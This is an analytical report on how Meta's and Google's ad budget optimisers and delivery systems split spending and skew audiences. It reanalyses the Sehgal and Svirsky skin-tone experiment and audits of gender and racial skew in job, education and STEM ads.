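Marginal cost is the cost of one more result. If the next like would cost 8 cents from one ad and 10 cents from another, moving a little money to the cheaper ad buys more likes for the same budget. The move also raises the cheaper ad's marginal cost and lowers the other's, so the budget is best divided when the two marginal costs are equal. *HOB* (2025) proves this for advertising channels that share a budget, provided the best division gives each channel some money.

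A single pacing multiplier can produce the same outcome. If all ad sets in a second-price auction bid the same maximum amount per result, each buys every result available below that price and none above it. Meta's campaign-level pacing could work this way, but Meta does not say how it adjusts individual ad sets' bids.

How far a small advantage moves the money depends on how steeply costs rise. Gangopadhyay, Chiappa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Budget Optimization for Multichannel Advertising Using Combinatorial Bandits*, model the results from spending x dollars as a power law, which without its noise term is

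results = a x^ω

Here a measures how productive the ad is, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. One more dollar brings about aωx^(ω − 1) results. Setting this equal for ads A and B with the same ω gives

x_A / x_B = (a_A / a_B)^(1/(1 − ω))

This has the same form as the amplification exponent, with k = 1/(1 − ω), if a stands for the underlying rate. Suppose ad A would bring 5% more results than ad B for any equal amount of money:

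| ω | Results when spending doubles | k | Ad A's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | 2 | 52.4% |
| 0.8 | × 1.74 | 5 | 56.1% |
| 0.9 | × 1.87 | 10 | 62.0% |
| 0.95 | × 1.93 | 20 | 72.6% |
| 0.99 | × 1.99 | 100 | 99.2% |

A 5% advantage hardly moves the budget when costs rise steeply, but it moves nearly all of it when costs are almost flat. A good bandit algorithm keeps reducing the worse ad's share as evidence accumulates. This optimiser stops at a fixed split however much data it has. If ω were 0.9, it would give the better ad only 62% of the budget even if it knew both cost curves exactly.

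This limit may protect the darker-skinned ad less than the table suggests. The formula assumes that each ad's costs rise with its own spending, which is reasonable when two ads reach different people. But two photographs aimed at the same audience compete for the same impressions, so using up the cheap impressions raises the price for both. If every viewer slightly preferred the lighter-skinned picture, the optimiser could give it every impression without paying more than it would for a mixture. Costs would then limit the split only if viewers tired of seeing the same picture or if some of them preferred the other one.

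### The breakdown effect

In the table's examples, both ads end up with the same average cost per result because their cost curves have the same shape. When the shapes differ, the ad with the higher average cost can rightly receive more money. Advertisers who break a campaign's results down by ad or audience can mistake this for a misallocation, an error Meta calls the "breakdown effect".

Suppose the photographer spends $500 on two ad sets to get enquiries about weddings. Past customers are few, so the first enquiry from them costs $1 but each further one costs 4 cents more. In a broad audience, the first enquiry costs $2 and each further one costs only 0.625 cents more. The budget buys the most enquiries when the next one would cost $3 from either group:

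| | Past customers | Broad audience |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $100 | $400 |
| Enquiries | 50 | 160 |
| Average cost | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Cost of the next enquiry | $3.00 | $3.00 |

The broad audience gets 80% of the budget despite its higher average cost. If the photographer switched it off, the whole $500 would buy only about 135 enquiries from past customers, at $3.70 each, instead of the 210 that the 80/20 split buys. An even split would buy about 197. An amplification exponent calculated from the average results per dollar would be about −6, which would wrongly suggest that the optimiser favoured the worse option.

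Timing can have the same effect. Jon Loomer's *Meta's Breakdown Effect* describes Meta's example, in which $450 of a $500 budget goes to Instagram Stories and $50 to Facebook Stories. Facebook is cheaper at first, but Instagram is cheaper from the fourth day. By the tenth day, a result costs $2.70 on Instagram and $5.30 on Facebook, according to Kontra Agency's *What stops you from scaling Facebook campaigns?* Averages for the whole period don't show this change.

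This explanation is sound economics, but it does not show that any particular budget split was right. A system that had wrongly predicted rising costs for past customers could produce the same report, and Acronym, another agency, notes that advertisers cannot see the real-time costs that would show whether the prediction was correct. A fairer test would randomly assign similar campaigns to automatic or fixed budgets and compare their total results.

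### What Meta keeps private, and what is automatic by default

As Imana and colleagues point out, advertisers do not see Meta's bids, estimated action rates or quality scores, and Meta does not report what it pays for each user. In its public explanation, Instagram warns that Meta may make adjustments that affect auction outcomes and prices. Meta's bidding documentation gives no pricing formula, and its description of the campaign budget does not specify how much the optimiser explores or how quickly it abandons an ad set. Outsiders can measure how the optimiser splits the budget, but they cannot calculate from Meta's documents what the split should have been.

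As of late 2026, ads on Meta normally go through prediction, an auction and standard pacing, but advertisers can still choose whether ad sets share a budget. In May, *Meta Ads Ad Set Budget Sharing* (Berberi, 2026) described campaign budgets and separate ad-set budgets as alternatives. One exception is that advertisers can no longer switch off a campaign budget if the campaign has more than 70 ad sets. Meta also steers advertisers with an "opportunity score", which rates how well optimised an account is and comes with recommended changes. Search Engine Land's *Meta adds 'automatic adjustments' to ad accounts, raising concerns* reported that another feature could raise or lower budgets without the advertiser's explicit approval.

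At Google, the degree of automation depends on the product and the settings. Google describes automatic budget allocation in Display & Video 360, its service for buying display and video ads, as a setting for an "insertion order", a group of related ad purchases. Its guidance on learning periods still refers to manual bidding per click. Neither company's documentation gives the share of advertising money that automatic budgets control.

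## The skin-tone experiment on Meta's budget optimiser

Sehgal and Svirsky tested Meta's budget optimiser from outside the company, using Instagram ads for wedding photographers. They first ran a preregistered experiment with 34,419 viewers to measure whether people like photographs of light-skinned models more often than photographs of darker-skinned ones. They then ran a much smaller exploratory test of how the budget optimiser treats the same photographs, spending about $250 with the tool on and about $250 with it off. The 64% share for light-skinned models comes only from this second test.

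### The photographs

Wedding photographs usually differ in lighting, pose and clothes as well as the models' skin colour, and these differences also affect how many people press Like. Sehgal and Svirsky therefore used a light-skinned and a darker-skinned version of each scene, plus a cropped copy of each. Cropping removes details such as the dress or the flowers, so skin fills more of the picture. If viewers favour light skin, cropping should raise the like rate of the light-skinned photograph by more than that of the darker-skinned one. The researchers registered the difference between these two gains in advance as their main outcome.

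This measure cancels out a feature that helps one photograph equally in both versions, such as better lighting, but not a nicer dress, which cropping removes from one version. Differences like the dress are less likely when both photographs began as the same picture, as they did in four of the six sets. The researchers darkened the skin in Photoshop in two of those sets and lightened it in the other two. The remaining two sets used different models in the same pose.

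Each of the 24 ads ran in the Instagram feed for one day with a budget of $18.39. The ads used Meta's "engagement" objective and targeted US adults interested in wedding photography. This audience contained about 9.6 million people, so few users probably saw two versions of the same picture.

### What viewers liked

The researchers also ran the 24 ads separately in each of the 50 US states, and again in Brazil. The table gives the like rates for all three rounds. Its last column is the light-skinned photographs' gain from cropping minus the darker-skinned photographs' gain.

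| Round | Light, uncropped | Light, cropped | Darker, uncropped | Darker, cropped | Extra gain for light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main US round (34,419 viewers) | 18.4% | 30.8% | 18.3% | 24.1% | 6.6 points |
| 50 states (43,385 viewers) | 12.6% | 14.1% | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.6 points |
| Brazil (131,219 viewers) | 14.1% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 15.0% | 1.3 points |

In the main round, uncropped photographs of light-skinned and dark-skinned people did almost equally well, but cropping helped the light-skinned group about twice as much. Sehgal and Svirsky estimate the extra gain at 6.4 points (standard error 0.9) in a regression that leaves out 260 viewers of unknown gender.

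That standard error is close to what you would get if every viewer were an independent observation. But there were only six scenes, and a different six might have given a different answer. A stricter check is to calculate the extra gain separately for each scene. It favours light skin in all six, by 4.2 to 12.4 points. The average is 8.7 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the main result holds up well.

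The simpler comparison of 23.1% with 20.7% is less reliable because it pools cropped and uncropped photographs, and the researchers treated it as a secondary measure. Light-skinned photographs had the higher like rate in five of the six sets, although their lead in one of those was only a third of a percentage point, and they trailed by 2.4 points in the sixth. The average gap across sets is 2.1 points with a standard error of 1.3, which is compatible with no general preference.

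Sehgal and Svirsky calculate from the same two rates that an advertiser would have to spend $1,159 on ads with darker-skinned models to get the engagement that $1,000 buys with light-skinned ones. This assumes that reaching a viewer costs the same in both cases. In the experiment, however, equal budgets reached more viewers with the darker-skinned photographs (17,635 against 16,784). The light-skinned photographs earned 3,880 likes and the darker-skinned ones 3,650, so if every ad spent its full budget, the advertiser would need about $1,063 rather than $1,159. The lower figure is more relevant to the optimiser, which compares results per dollar.

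### Who saw the photographs

Meta showed the four versions to different mixes of men and women. Cropping raised men's share of viewers from 15% to 60% for photographs of light-skinned models and from 19% to 47% for those of darker-skinned models. It therefore changed the audience as well as the picture, and the audience changed more for light-skinned models.

When Sehgal and Svirsky added viewers' gender and age to their regression, the extra gain fell only from 6.4 to 5.6 points. They cautiously concluded that the disparity comes from users' preferences, either alone or combined with choices by Meta that the researchers could not observe.

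The adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, explain that an ad affects who sees it, so controlling for the audience can introduce bias even in a randomised experiment. For example, Meta's system might show each photograph to the men it predicts will like that photograph. The men who saw one photograph would then differ from those who saw the other, and comparing only men would not remove that difference.

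Gender and age are also only a small part of what Meta knows about its users. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's internal data, including the numerical profile that its systems use to match users with ads. The study examined 20,865 advertiser tests that optimised for engagement and gave each version the same target audience and budget. The audiences that the versions reached differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation in 17% of comparisons on ordinary traits such as age, gender and type of phone, and in 29% of comparisons on components of the internal profile.

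Race is probably among the missing traits. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, so Sehgal and Svirsky could not control for it. An article from Northeastern University (2022) describes research in which an ad's image affected Facebook's delivery system more than anything else about the ad. In the article, the computer scientist Alan Mislove says that race and gender help predict who will click. If Meta showed the light-skinned and darker-skinned photographs to different racial groups, the photographs' like rates would partly reflect how readily each group presses Like in general.

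The 50-state round gives some idea of how much the audience matters, because it involved 1,200 ads at once and Meta warned that it could not optimise properly for so many. The extra gain for light skin fell to 1.6 percentage points. Overall like rates fell from 22% to 12%, but this explains only part of the decline, because cropping helped light-skinned photographs 27% more than darker-skinned ones in the main round and only 13% more in the state round. This pattern is consistent with viewers having a real preference that Meta amplifies by choosing who sees the ads. However, the researchers could not find out what Meta had switched off, so other explanations remain possible.

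### The Brazilian round

The Brazilian ads used the same photographs with Portuguese captions. In these ads, the light-skinned photographs were already 1.9 points ahead before cropping. The researchers say this makes the result harder to interpret, but they regard the main finding as confirmed.

The results for individual sets are more mixed. Cropping favoured light skin in four of the six sets and darker skin in two. In the set showing a couple holding hands, it favoured darker skin by 12.8 points, and the average across all six sets is slightly negative, at −0.7 points. The regression's standard error rounds to zero, which is implausible when the sets differ this much. The simple gap in like rates does recur in Brazil. Light-skinned photographs had the higher rate in five of the six sets and led overall by 15.8% to 13.4%.

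Even so, the photographs showing darker skin earned more likes in total in Brazil, 9,588 against 9,375, because they reached about 20% more people. If the ads spent their equal budgets in full, each like for these photographs cost about 2% less, so an optimiser that directed money towards cheaper likes would not have favoured light skin on that basis. The researchers did not test the budget tool in Brazil.

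### Turning the budget tool on

Sehgal and Svirsky tested the optimiser by running the six sets of four ads with it off and with it on. Each set cost about $41.50 either way. With the optimiser off, every ad received close to a quarter of its set's money, so in total $124.52 was spent on ads with light-skinned models and $124.40 on ads with darker-skinned models. With it on, the totals were $159.43 (64%) for light-skinned models and $89.70 (36%) for darker-skinned models. The ads with light-skinned models also got 69% of the viewers.

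The tool benefited the advertiser. The optimised campaigns earned 3,308 likes, 32% more than the 2,500 earned by the others, for practically the same money.

Whether the tool amplified a small difference depends on how large the difference was with the tool off. Sehgal and Svirsky do not calculate likes per dollar, so the calculations here use the likes and spending their appendix lists for every ad. With the tool off, light-skinned photographs earned 10.22 likes per dollar and darker-skinned ones 9.86, a lead of 3.6%. Light-skinned photographs had a larger lead in likes per viewer (29.1% to 25.9%), but they also cost more to show, at $28.46 per thousand viewers compared with $26.27 for darker-skinned ones.

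Even the 3.6% lead could be due to chance, since it comes from 1,273 likes against 1,227 and has a standard error of about 4%. This makes the amplification exponent uncertain too. A 64/36 split implies an exponent of about 5 if the rates are likes per viewer, and about 16 if they are likes per dollar. After allowing for chance, the likes-per-dollar exponent could be as low as 5, and it has no upper limit because the true lead could be zero.

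The next table compares the two halves of the test. The first number in each cell is the ad's likes per dollar with the tool off, and the second is the ad's share of the set's spending with the tool on.

| Set | Light, uncropped | Light, cropped | Darker, uncropped | Darker, cropped | Total share for light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 12.8 → 66% | 8.0 → 17% | 10.5 → 15% | 8.1 → 2% | 83% |
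| Hands | 7.2 → 20% | 8.1 → 29% | 6.1 → 4% | 8.5 → 47% | 49% |
| Keyhole dress | 12.3 → 65% | 6.9 → 0% | 12.1 → 34% | 6.8 → 0% | 66% |
| Racerback dress | 13.0 → 0% | 22.9 → 78% | 13.5 → 0% | 21.0 → 22% | 78% |
| Torso | 10.1 → 82% | 6.1 → 0% | 10.3 → 18% | 4.7 → 0% | 82% |
| V-back dress | 8.4 → 23% | 7.1 → 3% | 9.5 → 74% | 7.0 → 0% | 26% |

In five of the six sets, the ad that earned the most likes per dollar with the optimiser off received the largest share of the budget with it on. The exception was the torso set, where the two leading ads were only 3% apart. In the hands and V-back sets, the best-performing ad showed darker skin and received the most money, which would not have happened if the optimiser simply favoured light skin.

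The same numbers probably explain why the optimiser put more money into uncropped photographs despite their lower like rates, which Sehgal and Svirsky could not explain. Uncropped photographs cost about $23 per thousand viewers, compared with $34 for cropped ones, and earned 9% more likes per dollar with the tool off. With the tool on, they received 67% of the budget, slightly more than light-skinned models did.

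In the keyhole set, the two uncropped ads received 128 and 126 likes on equal budgets, a difference of 1.5% in likes per dollar, and the optimiser then split the money 65% to 34%. This looks like the clearest case of amplification, but a lead of two likes is far too small to show that viewers preferred either picture, because the standard error of the lead is more than 12% with counts of this size.

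Cropping made a much clearer difference than complexion. In every set, the two best ads with the optimiser off were either both cropped or both uncropped, and the optimiser put at least three quarters of the money into ads of that kind. Within that kind, its choice between light and darker skin matched the earlier results in five of the six sets. Tossing a coin would match at least five about 11% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the optimiser follows likes per dollar when the differences are large, but it tells us little about what happens when they are small.

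### How much the 64% proves

Sehgal and Svirsky use a chi-squared test to compare spending with the tool on and off, and report a p-value below 0.001. A chi-squared test is meant for counts of independent events, such as people or coin tosses. The dollars here are not independent, because once the optimiser favours an ad, that shapes thousands of later decisions. The result also depends on the currency unit. Their amounts in dollars give a test statistic of about 24, which is highly significant. The same amounts would give about 2,400 in cents but only 2.4 in units of ten dollars, which is not significant.

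Pal and Susarla measured a similar problem in a Meta campaign of their own. They ran three versions of an ad for a week, with about 33,600 impressions each, and compared the share of impressions that went to women. Two of the versions differed by 2.1 percentage points. Treating impressions as independent gave a standard error of 0.37 points, which would make the difference highly significant. But the share varied so much over the week that the realistic standard error was 1.84 points, about five times larger, and the difference was no longer significant. Click rates did not have this problem. This suggests that treating impressions as independent is fairly safe when measuring how people respond to an ad, but not when measuring what the delivery system decides, including how much it spends on each ad.

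The photo set is a more suitable unit of analysis, since each set had its own budget. Light-skinned models received clearly more than half in four sets, about half in one and much less than half in one. The six shares average 64%, with a standard error of 9 points and a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 88%. That interval includes an even split, so six sets are too few to rule out that the optimiser has no overall tendency to favour light skin.

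Chance could plausibly explain the result, because some bandit algorithms produce very uneven splits between equally good ads. If every split between 0% and 100% were equally likely, the average of six sets would be 64% or more, or 36% or less, about a quarter of the time.

The optimiser seems to have made some decisions very early. Six of the 24 ads reached fewer than ten people, and the two cropped torso photographs reached nobody. Viewers' responses during that campaign cannot explain why those two ads received no money, but Meta's advance predictions may, particularly if they drew on earlier rounds of the same experiment. However, the six ads form three pairs, each showing both complexions with the same cropping, so the early exclusions are stronger evidence of an effect of cropping than of skin colour.

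Differences between the photographs may also have contributed. The appendix numbers the six sets, and if it lists them in the same order as the description of the design, the flowers and torso sets are the two that used different people as models. Light-skinned models received 83% of the money in those two sets, but 55% in the four where Photoshop produced the difference in complexion. The high shares in the flowers and torso sets could reflect a more attractive model or a better photograph. With only six sets, this contrast could be chance, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole 64% to skin colour.

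Sehgal and Svirsky interpret the result as a neutral tool reinforcing viewers' bias. They do not claim that Meta set out to favour anyone, and they say it is far from clear whether the company broke any law.

One result in the appendix supports them. With the tool on, light-skinned photographs earned more likes per dollar in all six sets, by between 3% and 31%. If complexion made no difference, all six sets would favour the same skin tone only about 3% of the time. However, an ad that starts badly by chance gets little money afterwards, so its average has little chance to recover and can make the ad look worse than it is. This bias does not explain the V-back set, where the light-skinned photographs received only 26% of the money and still earned 10% more likes per dollar. Light skin therefore plausibly had a modest advantage in these campaigns, whether because of viewers' tastes or the audiences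 that Meta chose.

Burtch and colleagues, several of whom work for Meta, do not discuss the experiment, but they defend showing different ads to different people. They call this intentional and "not a design flaw", because an advertiser usually wants to know how an ad will perform with the audience Meta would find for it. This is a reasonable answer for an advertiser who wants likes, but it does not address the effect on the people in the photographs, who lose exposure whether the cause is the viewers' taste or Meta's choice of viewers.

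Sehgal and Svirsky's study appeared in the programme of the American Economic Association's 2023 conference and as a working paper in December 2024. In May 2026, the economics index IDEAS listed no journal version, and Sehgal does not include the paper among the selected publications on his website. The 50-state and Brazilian rounds did not test the budget tool, so the 64% figure comes from only one run of six small campaigns.

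A better test would use about two dozen sets. If shares vary between sets as much as they did here, that would give an 80% chance of detecting a true average share of 64%. At $41.50 a set, the optimised campaigns would cost only about $1,000.

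## When the system chooses a different audience for each ad

Every wedding photograph in the skin-tone experiment had the same target audience, but cropping a picture changed the mix of men and women who saw it. The platform makes a separate prediction for each user and each ad, so two ads with identical targeting can reach different people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

A skewed audience is evidence of amplification only if the groups differ more in how often they see the ad than in how interested they are in it. Most audits don't measure that interest. They count who saw an ad, and a few also count who clicked.

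### Three causes of a skewed audience

The number of times a group g sees an ad is

impressions_g = N_g × W_g

where N_g is the number of chances to show that group an ad while the campaign runs, and W_g is the fraction of those auctions that the ad wins. W_g rises with the group's predicted response and falls as rivals bid more for the group.

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for two job ads. The platform predicts that 2.2% of men and 2.0% of women will click on the first ad, and the reverse for the second. The first ad is then worth 2.2 cents in an auction to reach a man and 2.0 cents in one to reach a woman. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.9 and 2.3 cents, the first ad wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, its audience is 75% male and the second ad's audience is 75% female. As with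 the two photographs, the effect would be much smaller if the rivals' bids were more widely spread.

Differences in auction prices can skew an ad's audience even when men and women have the same tastes. Suppose everyone has a predicted click rate of 2.0%, but the strongest rival bids between 0.5 and 2.5 cents for men and between 1 and 3 cents for women. The ad wins 75% of the auctions for men and 50% of those for women, so 60% of its audience is male.

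Real differences in interest or qualification affect who sees an ad by changing the platform's predictions of who will click. A platform that correctly predicts that nurses click on nursing jobs will show those jobs mostly to women, because most nurses are women. An outsider who sees only the audience cannot tell whether the prediction was based on a real difference or a stereotype.

Less accurate predictions for one group can also skew an ad's audience. Pal and Susarla simulated a system that first picks the 50 ads with the highest predicted click rates for each user, out of 500, and then shows the one with the highest bid. When they added random error to one ad's predictions for women, women's share of its impressions rose from 43% to 62%, although their true click rates stayed the same. Errors that raised the predictions put the ad in the top 50 for many women who would otherwise have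 had no chance of seeing it. Errors that lowered them lost the ad far fewer impressions, because it seldom made the top 50 anyway. Pal and Susarla deliberately chose a very large error, and a much smaller one would move the share by only about two points.

Auditors cannot see a platform's predictions or the rival bids, so they usually run two ads at the same time with the same target audience and budget. Both ads then face the same users and the same competition. If the audiences they reach still differ, the platform must be treating the ads differently, either from the start or because of early clicks.

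### The price of reaching women

*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2017) reports a test of a Facebook ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths in 191 countries. The ad was set to reach both sexes. Men received about 2.53 million impressions and women 1.98 million, although women who saw the ad clicked more often than men in every age group.

The 2019 *Management Science* version of *Algorithmic Bias?* attributes the imbalance to price. Younger women are a prized audience, so other advertisers outbid those seeking cheap views. Lambrecht and Tucker found that Facebook's suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women. In separate data from a retail campaign, women under 45 who clicked were more likely than men to add something to their shopping basket, which would justify higher bids. The imbalance was not significantly larger in countries where fewer women work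 or go to school, so they found no sign that the algorithm had learned local prejudice.

A click cost about 9 cents for either sex, which seems to contradict this explanation. But women clicked about 27% more often, so each impression shown to a woman cost about 27% more. Because clicks cost the same, an optimiser looking for the cheapest ones would have had no reason to move money from men to women.

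Lambrecht and Tucker report clicks as well as impressions, so their data allow a rough estimate of the amplification exponent, with men and women as the options the system chooses between. The table includes their smaller repeats on other platforms.

| Platform | Women's share of impressions | Women's click rate | Men's click rate | Exponent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 43.9% | 0.18% | 0.14% | −1.0 |
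| Google | 41.4% | 1.71% | 0.97% | −0.6 |
| Instagram | 14.0% | 0.27% | 0.59% | 2.3 |
| Twitter | 44.1% | not available | not available | – |

The exponents for Facebook and Google are negative, which means that the group with the higher click rate saw the ad less. Delivery on those platforms therefore opposed the measured preference instead of amplifying it. Only the Instagram result resembles amplification, but its figure for women is based on about four clicks.

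These exponents assume that equal numbers of men and women were available. They are also based on click rates among people the system had already selected. If women cost more to reach, the ad would mainly win auctions for women with unusually high predicted click rates, which would raise the measured rate for women. The true difference in interest could be smaller than the one in the table, or zero.

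In the Twitter test, women saw the ad less often than men even though they were cheaper to reach, which does not fit the price explanation. Lambrecht and Tucker spent $31 on 52,363 impressions for women and $46.84 on 66,243 for men, or 59 cents per thousand for women and 71 cents for men.

The evidence for a price effect on Facebook is better. *Discrimination through optimization* reports a test that varied only the budget. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. Because the ad stayed the same, differences in which ads men and women prefer cannot explain the change. Small budgets bought the cheapest impressions, which went disproportionately to men, so the audience was skewed without any preference being amplified. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says the same economics would affect ads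 for housing, insurance or shoes.

### Pictures that only software can see

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding ad alongside a cosmetics ad to study predicted relevance separately from price. With a blank image and no text, their audiences were 48% and 40% male respectively, a difference presumably due to the ads linking to different websites. Adding text and a headline changed little. Adding the pictures raised the bodybuilding ad's audience to more than 75% male and the cosmetics ad's to more than 90% female.

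In another test, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six hours. The ads' audiences soon almost switched, but click rates did not change enough to explain the switch. Facebook was apparently responding to the pictures themselves, not to how people reacted to them.

The researchers then made five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine pictures 98% transparent. Viewers saw a white square, but software could still read the image. All the ads had the same headline, text and link. When the ads targeted all US adults, the audience was about 58% male for the invisible masculine pictures and about 44% male for the feminine ones. With a smaller custom audience, the figures were 43% and 39%. In both tests, the invisible pictures reached almost the same mix of people as the visible versions.

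This is one of the few audits in which the underlying preference is known. Nobody can prefer one white square to an identical one, so the true gap between the ads was zero, and the system created a gap of 14 points. The exponent is undefined here. Facebook's software may have learned from men's and women's real responses to similar visible pictures, so we can't tell from this test whether its predictions exaggerated those responses. The test does show that a prediction can skew an audience before any viewer has reacted.

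The Meta campaign that Pal and Susarla ran used hidden text instead of hidden pictures. Its three versions were:

- a generic ad, whose audience was 34.5% female;
- the same ad with a phrase aimed at women in the metadata, where the algorithm could read it but viewers could not (36.6%);
- an ad that also displayed the phrase "Women applicants encouraged" (35.9%).

Pal and Susarla attribute the 2.1-point rise from the first version to the second to the algorithm, and the 0.7-point fall from the second to the third to the visible ad. They conclude that about three quarters of the total movement was algorithmic. But neither change is statistically significant. With a lower bid and only about 1,600 impressions in total, both changes reversed direction, and again neither was significant. At the higher bid, the campaign would have needed to run for about six weeks instead of one to have an 80%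 chance of detecting a 2.1-point effect.

The second step is also hard to interpret. A viewer receives an ad before reacting to it, so the visible phrase can change the audience only if Meta's system reads it or learns from earlier viewers' responses. Pal and Susarla acknowledge that such learning could explain the fall. The comparison with the third version therefore does not isolate the viewers' response. Comparing the first two versions is a sound way to isolate the algorithm's response, and could be useful in a larger experiment.

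### How common divergent delivery is

The engagement tests mentioned earlier were part of Burtch and colleagues' sample of 181,890 A/B tests, in which advertisers compare versions of a campaign on randomly assigned users. Across the whole sample, the audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation in 22% of comparisons. For a trait that half the users have, a fifth of a standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, such as 55% women against 45%.

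They also examined 3,204 "Lift" tests, which compare people eligible to see a campaign with a control group from whom Meta withholds it. Only 0.16% of those comparisons exceeded the same threshold. Both groups go through the same delivery process, and Meta removes the ad from the control group only at the last moment. The contrast confirms that the imbalance in A/B tests comes from delivery, not faulty randomisation.

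Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by giving every version the same objective, audience, budget, bidding strategy and manually chosen placement. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance under the strictest version of this rule, but only three tests in their sample met it. They found 17 more in a search over two years and ran one themselves. It is unclear how well these 21 tests represent ordinary campaigns. Matching only the objective, audience and budget is not enough, because the ads with invisible pictures matched on all three and still reached different people.

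These findings don't measure amplification, because many of the advertisers were comparing different settings as well as different ads, and Burtch and colleagues do not estimate how much each group would have liked each version if everyone had seen it.

### Jobs and colleges with similar requirements

Ali and colleagues also advertised eleven kinds of job to the same target audience with the same bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and the ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. But men may be more interested in lumber work, or more likely to have the experience it requires.

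In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) ruled out differences in qualification by pairing similar jobs at companies with different workforces. Domino's and Instacart both recruit delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers are men and more than half of Instacart's are women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. The ads used neutral text and pictures, such as company logos.

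The researchers tested each pair of ads on three separate audiences. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant skew, with relatively more women seeing the ad from the company or industry that already employed more women. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine was significant, which could easily be chance. But the LinkedIn tests were small. Some had only about 450 impressions per ad for which the researchers could infer the viewer's sex, so those tests would probably have missed a skew of less than about 9 points.

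Two jobs can require the same qualifications without being equally attractive. Women might prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza, and Facebook might predict this correctly. Imana and colleagues argue that US law may not accept such a preference as a justification for showing the ads to different audiences, because it is unrelated to ability to do the job. Their audit measured only who saw the ads. To show that Facebook amplified the preference, they would also need to know how large it was.

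*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the same approach to race on Meta. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public universities that had a smaller share of Black students. All six offered online degrees, and most accepted the majority of applicants. Meta does not report viewers' race, so the researchers used voter records to target Black people in some parts of North Carolina and White people in others, and inferred each viewer's race from their location. They repeated each test with the areas reversed.

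The last two columns of the table give the Black share of the for-profit college's audience minus the Black share of the public university's, for the two runs.

| Colleges | Black students | Neutral ads | Realistic ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer / Colorado State | 79% / 7% | 6 and 7 points | 10 and 11 points |
| American InterContinental / Fort Hays State | 29% / 2% | 3 and 2 points | 12 and 13 points |
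| Monroe / Arizona State | 42% / 7% | 4 and 5 points | 9 and 12 points |

The neutral ads showed a campus or logo. The realistic ads came from the colleges' own campaigns and showed a Black person for the for-profit college and a White person for the public one. Five of the six neutral comparisons and all six realistic comparisons were statistically significant.

The significance tests treat each viewer as independent, an assumption that failed badly in Pal and Susarla's campaign. The assumption looks reasonable here because the second run of each test came within 1 to 3 points of the first, about what we would expect if viewers were independent. The effects with neutral ads are real but modest. Even a 7-point difference is only about 0.14 standard deviations, which is below Burtch and colleagues' threshold.

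Imana and colleagues show that a stronger implicit cue in the colleges' ads produces a larger skew, and they say that Meta amplifies these cues. But the faces changed what viewers saw as well as what the software could read, and Black and White viewers may have responded differently to them. Without click rates by race, we can't tell whether delivery exaggerated that difference.

The audit's only measure of underlying demand is enrolment, and by that measure the neutral ads reduced the difference between the colleges. Enrolment gaps of 72, 27 and 35 points corresponded to average delivery gaps of about 6.5, 2.5 and 4.5 points, roughly a tenth as large. Enrolment is a poor proxy for interest in an ad because it also depends on a college's location and past recruitment. Still, the comparison suggests that not every skew in delivery is amplification.

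A small skew can do harm whatever its cause. The researchers also advertised DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three for-profit universities with a history of lawsuits or fines over deceptive marketing. Black viewers made up a larger share of the audience for all three ads than for the ads for the paired public universities, and the difference was significant for two of them. In one run, DeVry's audience was 52% Black and Colorado State's was 44%.

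### Clicks, conversions and reach

The advertiser's goal determines which differences between groups affect delivery. Imana and colleagues reran their job ads with Facebook's "reach" objective, which asks the platform to show an ad to as many people as possible instead of looking for likely applicants. The difference between the paired audiences shrank for all three kinds of job but was still significant in seven of nine tests. Looking for likely applicants therefore seems to increase the skew, but Facebook also skews delivery when the advertiser asks only for views.

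Corpus and Koenecke compared two Google Search campaigns that a US state agency ran for 31 weeks in 2024 to promote a website for entrepreneurs. The campaigns had identical settings, except that one maximised clicks and the other maximised conversions, defined as a second click on the agency's website. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of impressions in the click campaign and 48.6% in the conversion campaign.

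Men clicked more often in the first campaign, and women converted slightly more often in the second. Each campaign's audience therefore leaned towards the group that produced more of the result the agency wanted, though the lean towards women was small and varied from week to week. The two campaigns also bid on the same keywords, so an impression that one won may have been unavailable to the other, which could have exaggerated the difference between their audiences.

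Of these audits, this one comes closest to showing delivery that follows and enlarges a measured preference. Google charges per click, and 56.3% of the first campaign's spending went on clicks from men, slightly more than their share of impressions. If clicks from men and women cost the same, men's click rate was about 5% higher. Men received 22% more impressions than women, which would imply an amplification exponent of about 4.

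The estimate is uncertain because the spending figures are also compatible with equal click rates, in which case there was no preference to amplify. The calculation also assumes that equal numbers of men and women searched for the keywords. Corpus and Koenecke cite an estimate that 58% of Google's users are men. If the same were true of these searches, the click campaign would have reached slightly fewer men than expected.

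### Legal decisions in Europe and the United States

Regulators can find discrimination on the basis of unequal outcomes alone, so they have not had to show that an algorithm amplified differences between groups. In 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta Ireland used an advertising algorithm with a discriminatory effect and had failed in its duty of care towards Dutch users. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), the Institute found discrimination by sex in access to job ads, but not by age.

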